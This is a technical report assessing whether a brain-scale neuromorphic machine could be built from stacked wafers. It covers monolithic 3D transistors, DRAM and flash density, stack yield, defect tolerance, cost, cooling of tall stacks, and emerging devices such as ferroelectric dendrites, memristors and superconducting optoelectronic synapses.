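Monolithic 3D would give much denser links than bonding, but nobody has gone beyond a few layers of transistors in ordinary silicon. The upper layers must be made at no more than about 400°C, while ordinary transistors need a step near 1,000°C, and even adding the impurities takes more than 600°C.

A group led by Qing Cao at the University of Illinois found a way to keep both hot steps away from the finished circuits. The researchers added the impurities first, separated sheets of silicon no more than 10 nanometres thick from a donor wafer, and pressed them onto the circuits with a roll laminator (O'Boyle, 2026, *A new way to build chips*). Bonding required no more than 200°C. They then built "junctionless" transistors, which have the same impurities throughout and so need no further hot treatment. The sheets bend to follow the surface underneath, which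 helps avoid the gaps that form when two rigid wafers meet.

The group made three layers of 625 transistors each and connected them into logic circuits and memory cells. The transistors carried at least three to four times as much current as those in monolithic chips made from other materials. Between 98% and 100% of the group's transistors worked, which O'Boyle calls a sign of strong potential for industry.

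This is impressive for a university cleanroom, but a commercial chip needs a much lower failure rate. If each transistor has a 98% chance of working, a circuit that needs all 625 transistors in one layer will work about three times in a million, and a processor has billions of transistors. Cao's group is now preparing to move the process to an industrial factory, and the failure rate there will be a better guide to its prospects than the number of layers.

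University researchers have used other materials to make a monolithic chip in a commercial factory. The chip, which Penn Engineering announced in 2025, has carbon nanotube transistors and resistive memory built above ordinary silicon at 415°C or below, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025). SkyWater, the American factory that made it, used 200-millimetre wafers and features of 90 to 130 nanometres, sizes that leading chipmakers used in the early 2000s.

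IBM has tried the opposite approach and made the lower transistors more resistant to heat. Its germanium-silicon transistors survived more than 900°C while engineers built a silicon layer above them. Copper wiring between the two layers would not have survived, so the method suits pairs of transistors that share wiring added afterwards.

Large chipmakers are working on such pairs more than on any other form of stacking. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one of the two transistor types that logic needs directly above the other. Samsung and Intel both presented working versions in 2026, with gates 42 and 45 nanometres apart. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026) reports that imec expects CFETs to be a candidate for production around 2033. Imec expects the smallest unit of a logic circuit to occupy 39 by 50 nanometres by 2038, compared with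 48 by 132 today. If the processors in the brain-scale machine shrank by the same factor of 3.2 by area, they would fill 15 wafers instead of 48.

None of this leads to dozens of monolithic layers, and a brain-scale machine doesn't need them. Bonded wafers already have enough links, so monolithic methods matter mainly for fitting more into each wafer.

### Why flash has hundreds of layers and DRAM has one

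DRAM density affects the wafer count more than any other fabrication limit, and it is growing slowly. A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor, which is accessed through a single transistor. For much of the industry's history, density doubled about every 18 months, according to SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania*. Micron's newest generation adds just over 30%. At that rate, doubling takes 2.6 generations, or about five years if a generation lasts two years. Choe's figures for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron differ by less than 4%, which suggests that a shared physical limit, rather than one company's mistakes, is slowing growth.

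TechInsights' *Memory Technology Roadmaps* (2026) reports that manufacturers are looking for new memory cell designs because conventional shrinking is near its end. In the next design, the transistor stands upright. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is roughly the width of the finest line the process can print. Today's cells take up 6F² and upright ones take up 4F², so the same process can fit 1.5 times as many cells in the same area.

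Samsung made its first working chip of this kind in March 2026 and aims for mass production in 2028, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Produces Sub-10nm 10a DRAM Working Die* (2026). SK hynix has also shown working cells. A 1.5-fold gain in density would bring the densest current memory from 0.59 to almost 0.9 gigabits per square millimetre. Kumar and colleagues needed about 1 gigabit per square millimetre to keep their 29-billion-neuron machine under 30 layers. That target looks reachable around 2030, provided that fine vias take up little of the chip.

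A full-brain machine needs denser memory. Fitting 375 terabytes into 20 DRAM wafers, which leaves ten wafers for logic in a 30-layer stack, takes 2.1 gigabits per square millimetre. If density doubles every five years, DRAM would reach that level in the mid-2030s, without allowing for vias. Reaching that density probably requires memory with many layers of cells on one wafer.

Flash memory already works this way. *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026) lists SK hynix in volume production at 321 layers and Kioxia and Sandisk starting on 332. Flash can have so many layers because the factory forms the cells in many of them together. It deposits hundreds of alternating films, etches deep holes through many of them at once, and lines each hole with a charge-trapping film and a thin silicon channel. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting film, so a single etch produces a column of identical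 cells.

Processors can't use this method. Each layer of logic has a different pattern, which the factory has to print separately, and its transistors need better silicon than a deposited film provides. The 300 layers in flash are deposited films, so they don't show that a chip could have 300 layers of logic, which would take something like 300 times the work of one layer.

Flash makers face limits too. Current weakens as the column of cells it flows through gets longer, and thick films bend the wafer. Kioxia and Sandisk therefore made two shorter stacks of 218 layers and bonded them. They stored four bits in each cell of the combined stack and regard this approach as a step towards more than 1,000 layers.

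Copying this for DRAM is hard mainly because of the capacitor, which is much taller than it is wide. In a multilayer chip it has to lie on its side, where it takes up more area, so Samsung's experimental 16-tier 3D DRAM won't hold 16 times as much as a flat chip with equally fine features. Samsung made the control circuits on a separate wafer and bonded them on. TweakTown's *Samsung shows off next-gen 3D DRAM tech* puts products after 2030, and 3DTested's *SK hynix reveals DRAM development roadmap through 2031* (2025) includes 3D DRAM among SK hynix's plans up to 2031. Given TSMC's record with its own targets, a forecaster should probably add a few years to both dates.

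High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the DRAM that sits beside AI processors, shows what manufacturers can stack in volume today. It consists of finished DRAM chips stacked on a base chip. Samsung began mass production of the fourth generation, HBM4, in February 2026, according to StorageReview's *Samsung Outlines 3D Memory Roadmap for AI Infrastructure at FMS 2026* (2026), and SK hynix has shown a version with 16 layers of DRAM.

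Analysts expected HBM to be the largest market for hybrid bonding. Then JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, raised the maximum height of a stack from 720 to 775 micrometres. That left room for 16 layers joined with ordinary solder bumps, so manufacturers postponed hybrid bonding to a generation due between 2027 and the end of the decade. The delay therefore had more to do with cost than with whether the bonding works.

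Stacking may add more area than the HBM3 figures suggest. Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection* (2026) estimates that HBM takes about three times the area of ordinary DRAM per gigabyte, which would increase the brain-scale machine's DRAM wafers from 96 to 288. Finer vias should avoid much of this extra area, but nobody has made them in mass-produced DRAM.

Memory on the processor chip itself, the kind Loihi 2 uses, is a much worse starting point. TSMC's latest design for its 2-nanometre process holds 37 megabits per square millimetre, about a twelfth as much as DRAM. Storing 375 terabytes this way would take around 1,150 wafers.

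### How failures multiply

If each added layer succeeds with probability y, and failures are independent, an n-layer stack succeeds with probability

P = yⁿ

| Layers | 95% success per layer | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 63% | 91% | 99% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 97% |
| 45 | 10% | 64% | 96% |
| 144 | 0.06% | 24% | 87% |

For half of all 144-layer stacks to work, each layer has to succeed 99.5% of the time. Manufacturers seldom publish their success rate per layer, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to that level.

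Failures late in the process are expensive because they ruin every layer underneath. If each layer has a 99% chance of success, a factory that tested only finished stacks would use about 610 wafers for every working 144-layer stack. Testing after each layer and stopping at the first failure would reduce this to about 325. Building the same machine as 48 stacks of three layers would take about 148. At 95% per layer, the short stacks would need 168 wafers, while the tall stack would need over 200,000 if tested only when finished.

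Yield is therefore a strong reason to split the machine up, unless the goal is compact brain scale.

Testing layers before bonding them greatly increases the share of stacks that work. With one fatal flaw per 10 square centimetres, a chip of 8 square centimetres has a 45% chance of working. If the chip is split into four layers of 2 square centimetres, each layer has an 82% chance, but all four work only 45% of the time, so stacking untested layers doesn't improve the yield. If the factory tests the layers and bonds only good ones, it throws away 18% of the layers and then loses only the stacks that fail in bonding.

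Kurshan and colleagues point out that when whole wafers are bonded, one faulty chip can spoil the stack it ends up in. Cutting the chips out and placing tested ones individually avoids this, but is slower and less precise. The finest connection spacing shown with this method in 2026 was 1 micrometre, five times as wide as the record for whole wafers. Sony has nonetheless bonded chips of over 400 square millimetres with connections 6 micrometres apart. TechSearch International (2025) lists lower yield losses as the reason for using tested chips.

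Covering 144 wafers with chips of 1 square centimetre would take about 100,000 placements, or 50 hours on a bonding machine rated at 2,000 an hour, so placement speed is no obstacle to building a single neuromorphic machine. The larger problem is that separate chips lose the fine wiring between neighbours unless a wafer underneath provides it, as in DarwinWafer.

### Living with defects

A stack of uncut wafers will always contain flaws. At one flaw per 10 square centimetres, each wafer has about 70, and 144 wafers have about 10,000. The machine would have about 332,000 nodes, so if every flaw disabled a different node, it would lose about 3% of them. Whether that loss matters depends on how the rest of the machine handles failed nodes.

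Cerebras, an American company that sells wafer-sized processors, handles such faults by building spare cores and links into each chip's grid of hundreds of thousands of cores. SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute* explains that when tests find a faulty area, the system reroutes connections around it, so programmers see what looks like a complete grid. The spare parts work for any algorithm, and they are enough to make a commercial product of a circuit that the simple yield formula would rule out.

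Many neuromorphic engineers hope their chips will tolerate faults without repair. They argue, as Mead did in 1990, that a neural network can do this because it spreads information over many neurons. The brain loses neurons throughout life and keeps working.

Kumar and colleagues simulated the cortex-like algorithm that their machine would run, disabled 50% or 75% of its columns (groups of neurons that act as units), and offered the result as evidence of fault tolerance. Random flaws would cause a loss of only 3%, so the test supports the claim for one kind of fault, in which scattered neurons stop responding.

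Disabling columns in a simulation does not test the worse ways hardware can fail, and the result applies to only one algorithm. A broken neuron circuit may fire constantly instead of falling silent, disturbing every neuron it feeds. A gap between two bonded surfaces can cut the vertical wires to every node above it, and a short circuit in the power supply can disable a whole wafer. The design also runs its neurons as software on digital processors, so a single wrong bit in a program can stop a processor and the quarter of a million neurons it runs.

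The result is also less useful for reaching a brain-scale count than it seems, because fault tolerance lets a builder use imperfect wafers but doesn't replace their missing capacity. If half of the columns are dead, the builder needs twice as many wafers, however well the surviving half performs.

For these reasons, the spare circuits in Cerebras's products are better evidence than the simulation, but they have only been shown to work in one layer. A tall stack would also need spare vertical wires and a way to isolate a faulty region's power supply.

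### Who would make it, and at what cost

Wafer-scale machines were once failed experiments, but AI has created a small commercial market for them. In a test on a small language model reported by SIGOPS, one Cerebras wafer produced 2,700 tokens (pieces of text) a second, while eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs, made with the same generation of TSMC process, produced 260. The wafer used slightly more energy per token than a single GPU, but less than half as much as the eight GPUs together, because it avoids sending data between chips.

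These wafers are poorly suited to holding a brain. Each stores tens of gigabytes on the chip, and at 40 gigabytes per wafer, storing 375 terabytes would take over 9,000 wafers. Their routers can also recognise only 32 destinations directly, whereas a neuron in the 2017 design has about 100 long-range targets, so software would have to relay many spikes.

TSMC's own system-on-wafer product may come closer. SIGOPS expects it to connect a wafer of processors to tens of terabytes of memory in 2027. At 20 terabytes each, 19 such systems would have enough memory for 10¹⁴ synapses. These systems would use conventional processors, but a company could use much of the same packaging to put neuromorphic chips on wafers. AI customers are paying for most of the technology that a brain-scale machine would need. For example, TSMC plans packages for 2029 with more than 14 times the area of the largest chip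 that can be printed in one step, and up to 24 stacks of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026).

The same customers also compete for factory space. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, and more large buyers are signing long-term supply contracts. According to TrendForce, TSMC plans to raise capacity for its hybrid-bonded stacks from a few thousand wafers a month in 2024 to between 10,000 and 15,000 by 2026. A TSMC executive told reporters that the company's advanced packaging as a whole still did not fully meet demand.

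One brain-scale machine would use 144 wafers, about 1% of a month's planned output. If a finished wafer costs $20,000, the silicon would cost around $3 million.

The main expense would be developing technology that no other customer wants. A 144-layer stack needs DRAM wafers thinned to a few micrometres, with unusually fine vias, and a bonding process that succeeds more than a hundred times in a row. Kurshan and colleagues cite projections of more than $1 billion to design a chip for a 3-nanometre process and $4 to $5 billion to develop the process itself. A special DRAM process might cost less because it could build on an existing one, but a memory maker would have to take engineers away from the most profitable products it has ever sold.

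Even once a tall stack is technically possible, it will therefore probably be built only if a government pays for its development or an AI product also needs one. SAIMEMORY's stack suggests that AI products could plausibly need around ten layers, and perhaps a few dozen by the late 2030s.

### How large each gap is

The table lists the requirements for the machine with 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. It gives both versions where a single tall stack and many short ones have different requirements.

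| Limit | Value in 2025–2026 | Value needed | What the gap calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers in one stack | 9 | 144 in one stack, or 3–5 in each of 48 | Invention for one stack, nothing new for short ones |
| Links through a wafer | About 1,500 per mm² | Under 400 per mm² | Nothing new |
| Alignment | Within 40 nm for one bonded pair | Within about 0.5 µm across the whole stack | Routine improvement |
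| Silicon transistor layers made on one wafer | 3 in a university laboratory | 1 if the wafers are bonded | Nothing new |
| DRAM density | 0.43–0.45 Gb/mm², newest about 0.59 | 0.45 for 144 layers, 2.1 for 30 | Routine improvement to about 1, then 3D DRAM, which is still experimental |
| Success per added layer | Seldom published | 99.5% for half of 144-layer stacks to work, 95% is tolerable for stacks of three | Probably invention for one stack, routine improvement for short ones |
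| Bypassing faults | Spare cores and links within one wafer | About 10,000 faults, including broken vertical wires | Extension of a proven method, untested in a tall stack |
| Factory capacity | 10,000–15,000 bonded wafers a month planned | 144 working wafers | A customer willing to pay for a special process |

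## Checking whether a stacked machine can be cooled

None of these fabrication limits accounts for heat. The human-scale machine that Kumar and colleagues designed in 2017 would give off 66 kilowatts, and a version with all 86 billion neurons would give off nearly 200. Each extra layer adds heat, but nearly all of it has to leave through the top and bottom of the stack, which stay the same size. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) points out that fans and heat sinks mainly cool the top. Heat from the lowest layer therefore has to pass through every layer above it.

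### How hot the stack gets inside

Imagine a slab that produces heat evenly throughout, with a cooler on one face and insulation on the other. At a distance x from the insulated face, all the heat produced between that face and x has to flow past. The flow per unit of area is therefore qx, and the temperature falls by qx/k per metre. Adding this up over the whole thickness gives

ΔT = qL² / 2k

Here ΔT is the temperature difference between the two faces, q is the heat produced per cubic metre, in watts, L is the thickness in metres, and k is the thermal conductivity, in watts per metre per degree. The temperature follows a parabola and is highest at the insulated face, as in a textbook problem from the University of Waterloo's *ME 353 Heat Transfer 1*. Doubling the number of identical layers doubles L and quadruples ΔT.

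The thermal conductivity, k, is the hardest value to determine. *Resolving the "Thermal Labyrinth" inside 3D-IC Stacks* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) measured it inside a pair of hybrid-bonded chips by polishing samples down to different depths. Silicon had a conductivity of 127, but the thin wiring layers had only 1 to 3 and the insulators 1 to 2. The bonded surface had a conductivity of over 9, higher than many engineers might expect, because it is full of copper pads.

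Wan and Iyer thin each wafer to about 7 micrometres of silicon. If wiring and insulation add 3 micrometres with a thermal conductivity of 2 W/m·K, their thermal resistance is 27 times that of the silicon. The full layer then has a conductivity of about 6.4 W/m·K.

Now suppose that the 66 kilowatts come from a single stack of 30 such layers, the height Kumar and colleagues hoped to stay under. That is 2.2 kilowatts per wafer, or 93 watts per square centimetre through one 300-millimetre face. The stack is 0.3 millimetres thick, so q is 3.1 × 10⁹ watts per cubic metre, and

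ΔT = (3.1 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁻⁴)² / (2 × 6.4) ≈ 22°C

If the stack were solid silicon, the difference would be about 1°C.

The same method gives a quarter of the temperature rise for a stack cooled on both faces, because heat then crosses at most half the stack's thickness.

| Stack | Total heat | Heat per cm² if one face is cooled | Rise, one face cooled | Rise, both faces cooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
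| 10 wafers at 1 kW each | 10 kW | 14 W | 1°C | 0.3°C |
| 10 wafers at 10 kW each | 100 kW | 141 W | 11°C | 3°C |
| 30 wafers, 29 billion neurons | 66 kW | 93 W | 22°C | 5°C |
| 144 wafers, 29 billion neurons | 66 kW | 93 W | 105°C | 26°C |
| 144 wafers, 86 billion neurons | 196 kW | 277 W | 310°C | 78°C |
| 144 wafers within the 200-watt limit | 0.2 kW | 0.3 W | 0.3°C | 0.1°C |

These figures leave out the coolant's temperature and the temperature rise across the cooler. Stacked DRAM should stay below about 100°C, so the 86-billion-neuron stack would probably be too hot even with both faces cooled.

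Real chips also produce heat unevenly. Guo and colleagues simulated a hotspot 10 micrometres wide that gave off 1,000 watts per square centimetre. Replacing the silicon with silicon carbide, which conducts heat about three times as well, lowered the peak temperature. Switching from silicon carbide to diamond gave a smaller further reduction, because much of the remaining resistance to heat flow came from the wiring and bonding layers.

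### Testing the claim about ten-wafer stacks

Kumar and colleagues considered the heat manageable because simulated ten-wafer stacks could handle 1 kilowatt per wafer with air cooling and 10 kilowatts with water. Both figures look reasonable inside the stack, where the formula gives a temperature rise of only 11°C even at 10 kilowatts per wafer. Removing the combined 100 kilowatts through the stack's faces is harder.

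*Thermal design and performance of 300 mm wafer scale system* (Parida and Tian, 2024) describes the nearest comparison, a single-wafer system from IBM. Water flowing through tiny channels in a silicon plate cooled the wafer, and the system's maximum design power was about 27 kilowatts, or 38 watts per square centimetre. A ten-wafer stack at the claimed limit would need to shed almost four times as much heat per square centimetre through one face, or about twice as much through each of two. Small test chips have shed much more heat per square centimetre than IBM's system, so the claim about water cooling is plausible, but IBM's system is well short of the claimed limit.

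The limit of 10 kilowatts per wafer applies to a stack of ten wafers. A taller stack has to send all its heat through the same faces, so each wafer can give off less. If the faces can pass 10 kilowatts with air cooling and 100 with water, a stack of 30 wafers is limited to about 0.33 kilowatts per wafer with air and 3.3 with water. The 30-wafer machine would give off 2.2 kilowatts per wafer, or 66 in total, so it would need water cooling and would use two-thirds of the 100 kilowatts. A stack of 144 wafers would be limited to about 0.7 kilowatts per wafer even with water, which is half of what each wafer in the machine with 86 billion neurons would give off.

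Nobody seems to have tested anything close to these heights. The cooling design that Kumar and colleagues cite matches an IBM patent by Khan, Kumar and Sikka (2020), *Cooling and power delivery for a wafer level computing board*. In that design, a holder grips four processor wafers by their edges, leaving room for heat sinks on the top, the bottom or both, and a hole in the circuit board lets air reach the underside. The patent contains no temperatures. Wan accepted that stacking makes chips more prone to heating, but argued that this was an acceptable tradeoff for machines that are mostly memory and whose logic is usually idle. Wan's thesis did not model temperature.

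Existing neuromorphic chips give some support to Wan's argument. Zhu and colleagues' DarwinWafer used 100 watts during its temperature test, less than a twentieth of 2.2 kilowatts. Kurshan and colleagues give TrueNorth's power density as 20 milliwatts per square centimetre, or 14 watts for a whole wafer. If each wafer used 100 watts, as DarwinWafer did, a 144-wafer stack cooled on one face would be only 23°C hotter inside than at the surface. A lower-power design than the 2017 one could therefore avoid much of the heat problem.

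### How blood cools the brain

The brain avoids the surface problem by sending blood through its whole volume to cool it. According to *Brain temperature and its fundamental properties*, a gram of brain tissue gives off an average of 0.66 joules a minute, or 0.011 watts. A gram takes up about a cubic centimetre, and the same volume of the 30-wafer stack would give off 3,100 watts, nearly 300,000 times as much.

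Without blood flow, even the brain's low heat output would be dangerous. If brain tissue conducts heat about as well as water, a slab 5 centimetres thick with one cooled face would be more than 20°C hotter on the other side. By the figures in *Cerebrovascular regulation during heat stress*, about 700 millilitres of blood flow through the brain each minute and leave only 0.3 to 0.5°C warmer than they entered. This carries away roughly 13 to 22 watts, which matches the brain's power use. The outer surface matters little for cooling. *Thermal Regulation of the Brain* explains that tissue more than 2 or 3 centimetres deep doesn't respond to the temperature outside unless the blood changes temperature too.

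### Running liquid between the layers

Engineers have tried to copy this for over a decade. R&D World describes a prototype by IBM and the Fraunhofer Institute in Berlin that piped water between the layers of a chip stack. IBM's project leader, Thomas Brunschwiler, said that coolers attached to the back of a chip "don't scale" to high-performance stacks. A later IBM method pumps a refrigerant-like fluid through gaps of about 100 micrometres at any level of the stack (Parida, Schultz and Chainer, 2018). The fluid doesn't conduct electricity, so it can touch the connections directly.

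The highest rates of heat removal come from channels inside a single chip. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* cites a design that removed more than 1,000 watts per square centimetre with very little pumping power. *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (2026) reports up to 3,000 watts per square centimetre for a newer design that uses a separate layer of pipes to feed tiny jets of liquid into the channels. Both figures are far above the 277 watts that the stack with 86 billion neurons would need to lose through one face.

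But a wafer is much wider than a chip, and a thin gap in the middle of a stack has little room for feed pipes. Removing 196 kilowatts takes about 2.3 litres of water a second if the water warms by 20°C. With one gap for every ten wafers, pushing each gap's share of the water across 30 centimetres would take more than ten atmospheres of pressure, even if the gap were 100 micrometres high and completely open. A gap beside every wafer would lower the pressure to a little over one atmosphere.

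The stack would then be about 16 millimetres tall instead of 1.4, with a volume of 1.1 litres, roughly that of a brain. The vertical wires, or vias, would have to cross the gaps. In the process that Wan and Iyer describe, vias are about seven times as long as they are wide, so vias 107 micrometres long would be about 15 micrometres wide. With their centres two widths apart, about 1,100 would fit in each square millimetre, or 550 if the water takes half the area. The machine needs fewer than 400, so the wiring still fits. Manufacturing is the bigger worry, because every gap can leak or clog, and each layer already has to be made successfully 99.5% of the time.

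Cooling from both sides is simpler and closer to use. imec simulated HBM stacked directly on a GPU and found a peak temperature of 141.7°C. A set of changes that included cooling both sides, merging memory chips and slowing the GPU brought the peak down to 70.8°C. One of those changes, halving the GPU's clock speed, lowered the peak from 120°C to below 100°C but made AI training steps 28% slower, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures*. A builder who only wants a brain-scale count could also slow the machine down, but one who needs it to run in real time has less room to do so.

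Better solid materials may help with hotspots. When a Stanford group surrounded a test heater with diamond "thermal scaffolding", the heater reached 48°C, compared with 304°C in ordinary silicon oxide. Tiwei Wei at Purdue University has sought patents on channels inside a chip's wiring layers, but the university lists the idea at technology readiness level 2, meaning a concept without a working prototype.

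Splitting the machine into 48 short stacks would make most of this effort unnecessary. Each would give off about 4 kilowatts, less than half what Kumar and colleagues thought air could remove from a ten-wafer stack. Only compact brain scale requires a tall stack, which would barely warm up at the 200-watt limit.

### Boahen's case for sending fewer signals

In *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence* (2022), Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen argues that a 3D chip can keep growing only if a shrinking share of its neurons send signals. He assumes that wires fill most of the chip, that sending signals along them uses most of the energy, and that a signal's energy is proportional to the distance it travels. Each neuron in the chip has its own output wire, whereas neurons in most neuromorphic chips share wires and send addresses in packets.

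Stacking a network in three dimensions saves energy by shortening its wires. For example, a network of 256 units with 80 connections each needs 102,400 length units of wire on a flat chip but only about 28,300 in a cube, so the flat version uses 3.6 times as much energy. In general, if the number of connections per unit grows with the length of its output wire, total wire length grows as M^2 on a flat chip and as M^1.5 in a cube, where M is the number of units.

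The cube is hard to cool because its heat can grow faster than its surface area. If the same fraction of units signals each time, heat grows in proportion to the amount of wire, as M^1.5. The chip's volume also grows as M^1.5, so its surface area, which grows as the two-thirds power of volume, grows only as M. The heat crossing each square centimetre therefore grows as √M. To keep this constant, the fraction of units that signal must fall as 1/√M.

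Going from 1 million units to 86 billion makes √M about 290 times larger. If 10% of the units could signal in the smaller chip, only about 0.03% could in the larger one. Each layer of Boahen's network has √M units, so the number of active units per layer stays fixed as the layers widen. Under this limit, the energy for one pass through the network grows only in proportion to M.

The argument follows from its assumptions, but two of them may not hold for a stack of wafers. The first is that heat leaves only through the outer surface. Coolant flowing between layers would also carry heat out from inside the stack, as blood does in the brain. The second is that signaling is the main use of energy. In *3D Silicon Brains*, a talk abstract, Boahen estimates that communicating a neuron's output takes 1,000 times as much energy as computing it. In the 2017 design, however, most of the power probably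 goes to processors and memory that are always running, so silencing neurons would save little unless the processors and memory could switch off too.

### Devices that respond to the order of pulses

If fewer neurons can signal, each signal has to carry more information. A standard artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs, so the order in which they arrive usually makes little difference. Boahen proposes a unit that responds only when pulses arrive in a particular order along a short stretch of dendrite. Five inputs can arrive in 120 different orders, so a unit that responds to only one order would fire rarely, and its firing would indicate that specific order.

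Boahen tested the principle in a computer model of a dendrite 60 micrometres long, divided into twenty segments. Pulses arrived at neighbouring segments 7 milliseconds apart. The first pulse raised the voltage at the tip of the dendrite. Each later pulse could raise the voltage of its own segment only if the previous segment's voltage was already raised, so pulses in the right order moved the raised voltage along the dendrite. The model needed almost four times the sodium channel density of an earlier model. Boahen regards this as realistic because the density is over ten times higher still in the part of a neuron where spikes start.

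The proposed electronic version is a transistor whose gate contains a ferroelectric, a material that keeps its electrical polarisation after a voltage pulse. StatNano (2022) reports that a device 1.5 micrometres long with five gates would imitate 15 micrometres of dendrite with five synapses. A machine with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 20 trillion of these devices. Boahen's group had a $2 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to pursue the idea.

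A year later, the Stanford researchers and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries presented a "nanodendrite", a modified transistor that turns on only if microsecond-long pulses arrive in the right order (summarized in StatNano, 2023). Another group made and measured a ferroelectric transistor with several gates that combine their inputs nonlinearly, as branches of a dendrite can (*Dendritic Computing with Multi-Gate Ferroelectric Field-Effect Transistors*, 2025). The group expects the device to suit vertical stacking because factories can add the ferroelectric layers above finished circuits. Both results are for individual devices, and no stacked chip containing a large network of them appears to exist, so the predicted saving in heat is still a calculation.

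Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?* reports a debate between Boahen and two sceptics of neuromorphic computing in general. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, objected that spikes are an inefficient way to represent numbers. This objection is strong against chips that encode a number as a count of spikes, but weaker against Boahen's proposal, which encodes information in which neurons fire and in what order. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said that the analogue electronics are very hard to build and integrate. This applies directly to ferroelectric dendrites, which would have to behave alike across trillions of copies. They would also need a way to learn which sequences matter, which a laboratory transistor that recognises one sequence does not provide.

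## Assessing forecasts that depend on new kinds of device

The wafer counts so far assume silicon transistors and DRAM. Some researchers expect to replace them with resistive devices that each store a synapse, superconducting circuits that signal with single photons, or stacked chips that combine light and electronics. Only the developers of the superconducting circuits give a date. At the density they expect, a full brain would take about 100,000 wafers instead of 144.

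### Memristive synapses

A memristor is a two-terminal device whose resistance depends on the voltage pulses it has received. In a common type, a pulse grows a thin conducting filament through an insulating film, and a pulse of opposite polarity partly dissolves it. A thicker filament lets more current through, which represents a stronger synapse. The resistance can be measured with a much lower voltage without changing it.

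In a crossbar array, which has a memristor wherever two wires cross, each device can take up as little as 4F², where F is the width of a wire. With wires 20 nanometres wide, 625 million devices would fit on a square millimetre, and 10¹⁴ would fit on just over two wafers. But most pairs of neurons don't connect, so many of those devices would go unused. The machine would need 23 wafers if a tenth of the crossings held synapses, and 226 if a hundredth did. It would need fewer wafers than the 96 required with DRAM only if more than about 2% of the crossings held synapses.

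Real arrays are much less dense. In a bare crossbar, current also leaks through the devices around the selected one, so most experimental chips pair each memristor with a transistor. The transistor stops the leak, but it takes up silicon and prevents engineers from simply stacking crossbars. One of the largest demonstrations is NeuRRAM, a chip that researchers at Stanford and other universities described in Nature in 2022. It has about 3 million memristors, each with its own transistor, so a brain-scale machine would need about 33 million such chips.

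Memristors avoid the heat problem that makes silicon transistors hard to stack, because factories can deposit memristor materials at temperatures that finished circuits survive. *Towards Reverse-Engineering the Brain* (Yoo, El-Srouji and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier Stanford chip with resistive synapses on top of foundry-made circuits, and describes stacks of synapses made from ferroelectric transistors in a chip's wiring layers. Making many layers of dense arrays whose devices behave alike remains unsolved.

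Filaments grow slightly differently in each device, and the same device can end up with a different resistance each time a pulse sets it. Suppose each of the 1,000 synapses on a column is off by about 10%. If they all excite the neuron, most of the errors average out and the total is off by only about 0.3%. But if half of them inhibit it, the currents mostly cancel, leaving a much smaller total, and the same error is about 10% of it. Engineers can measure and correct each device, but a machine that learns constantly would need this done repeatedly.

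Each change also wears the device out a little. Primavera and Shainline (2021), in *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware*, estimate how many updates a synapse must survive. They assume that about √k of a neuron's k inputs combine to trigger each spike, and that only those synapses change. Over a lifetime L, at a mean firing rate f, each synapse then changes

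N = L × f / √k

times. For a machine that lasts about 30 years, runs 10,000 times faster than the brain and has 1,000 inputs per neuron, N is about 3 × 10¹¹. At the brain's own speed, it is only about 30 million. Yoo and colleagues report that ionic synapses, which change their conductance by moving ions in and out of a channel, survive more than a billion read-write cycles. Such a device could outlast a real-time machine but would wear out in about five weeks in the faster one.

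Endurance is therefore less of an obstacle to running a brain-scale machine in real time than memristor critics sometimes suggest. It is harder to build a device that also meets the other requirements. Primavera and Shainline also want updates that take less than 100 nanoseconds and use less than 3 picojoules, with 4 to 8 bits of precision. In 2021 they knew of no technology that met all these targets at once. Neither they nor Yoo and colleagues predict when such a technology will be ready for a brain-scale machine.

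### Superconducting optoelectronic networks

In a superconducting optoelectronic network, each neuron has a tiny light source. A branching channel on the chip, called a waveguide, carries the light to all the synapses that the neuron feeds. The network needs no packets or routers, but engineers have to decide most of the wiring when they design the chip.

When a neuron fires, its light source gives off a faint flash. At each synapse, the flash reaches a superconducting nanowire carrying about 10 microamperes. A single photon can briefly make part of the wire resistive, which diverts the current into a circuit of Josephson junctions. Each junction is a pair of superconductors with a thin barrier between them, and it switches when the current passes a threshold. Each switch adds a fixed unit of magnetic flux to a superconducting loop, and the strength of the synapse sets the number of units.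 The current in the loop then fades through a small resistor, much as the voltage does in the integrate-and-fire equation.

The synapse's strength is a current that circulates in another loop. A loop 5 micrometres square can hold over a thousand levels of strength, and updates don't wear it out because the material doesn't change. But if the machine warms up, all the stored strengths are lost unless engineers find a way to copy them elsewhere first.

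The number of photons in a flash varies at random. If an average of n photons arrive and the wire detects 70% of them, it misses the whole flash with probability

P = e^(−0.7n)

Seven photons are enough to bring this below 1%, whereas a room-temperature light sensor without an amplifier needs about 5,000. Primavera and Shainline calculate that refrigeration cancels most of this energy saving, so both kinds of receiver use about the same energy per signal. The remaining advantage is that the light sources can be about a thousand times dimmer, which matters a good deal because silicon emits light very poorly.

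*Superconducting optoelectronic circuits for neuromorphic computing* (2016) proposed the platform. Six years later, *Demonstration of Superconducting Optoelectronic Single-Photon Synapses* (2022) reported the first chip to combine the photon detectors with Josephson junctions. Its synapses used about 0.033 femtojoules (fJ) per event, excluding cooling. If cooling multiplies this by a thousand, the figure is 33 fJ, which is within the target of 20 to 200 fJ. Neither figure includes the energy used by the light source.

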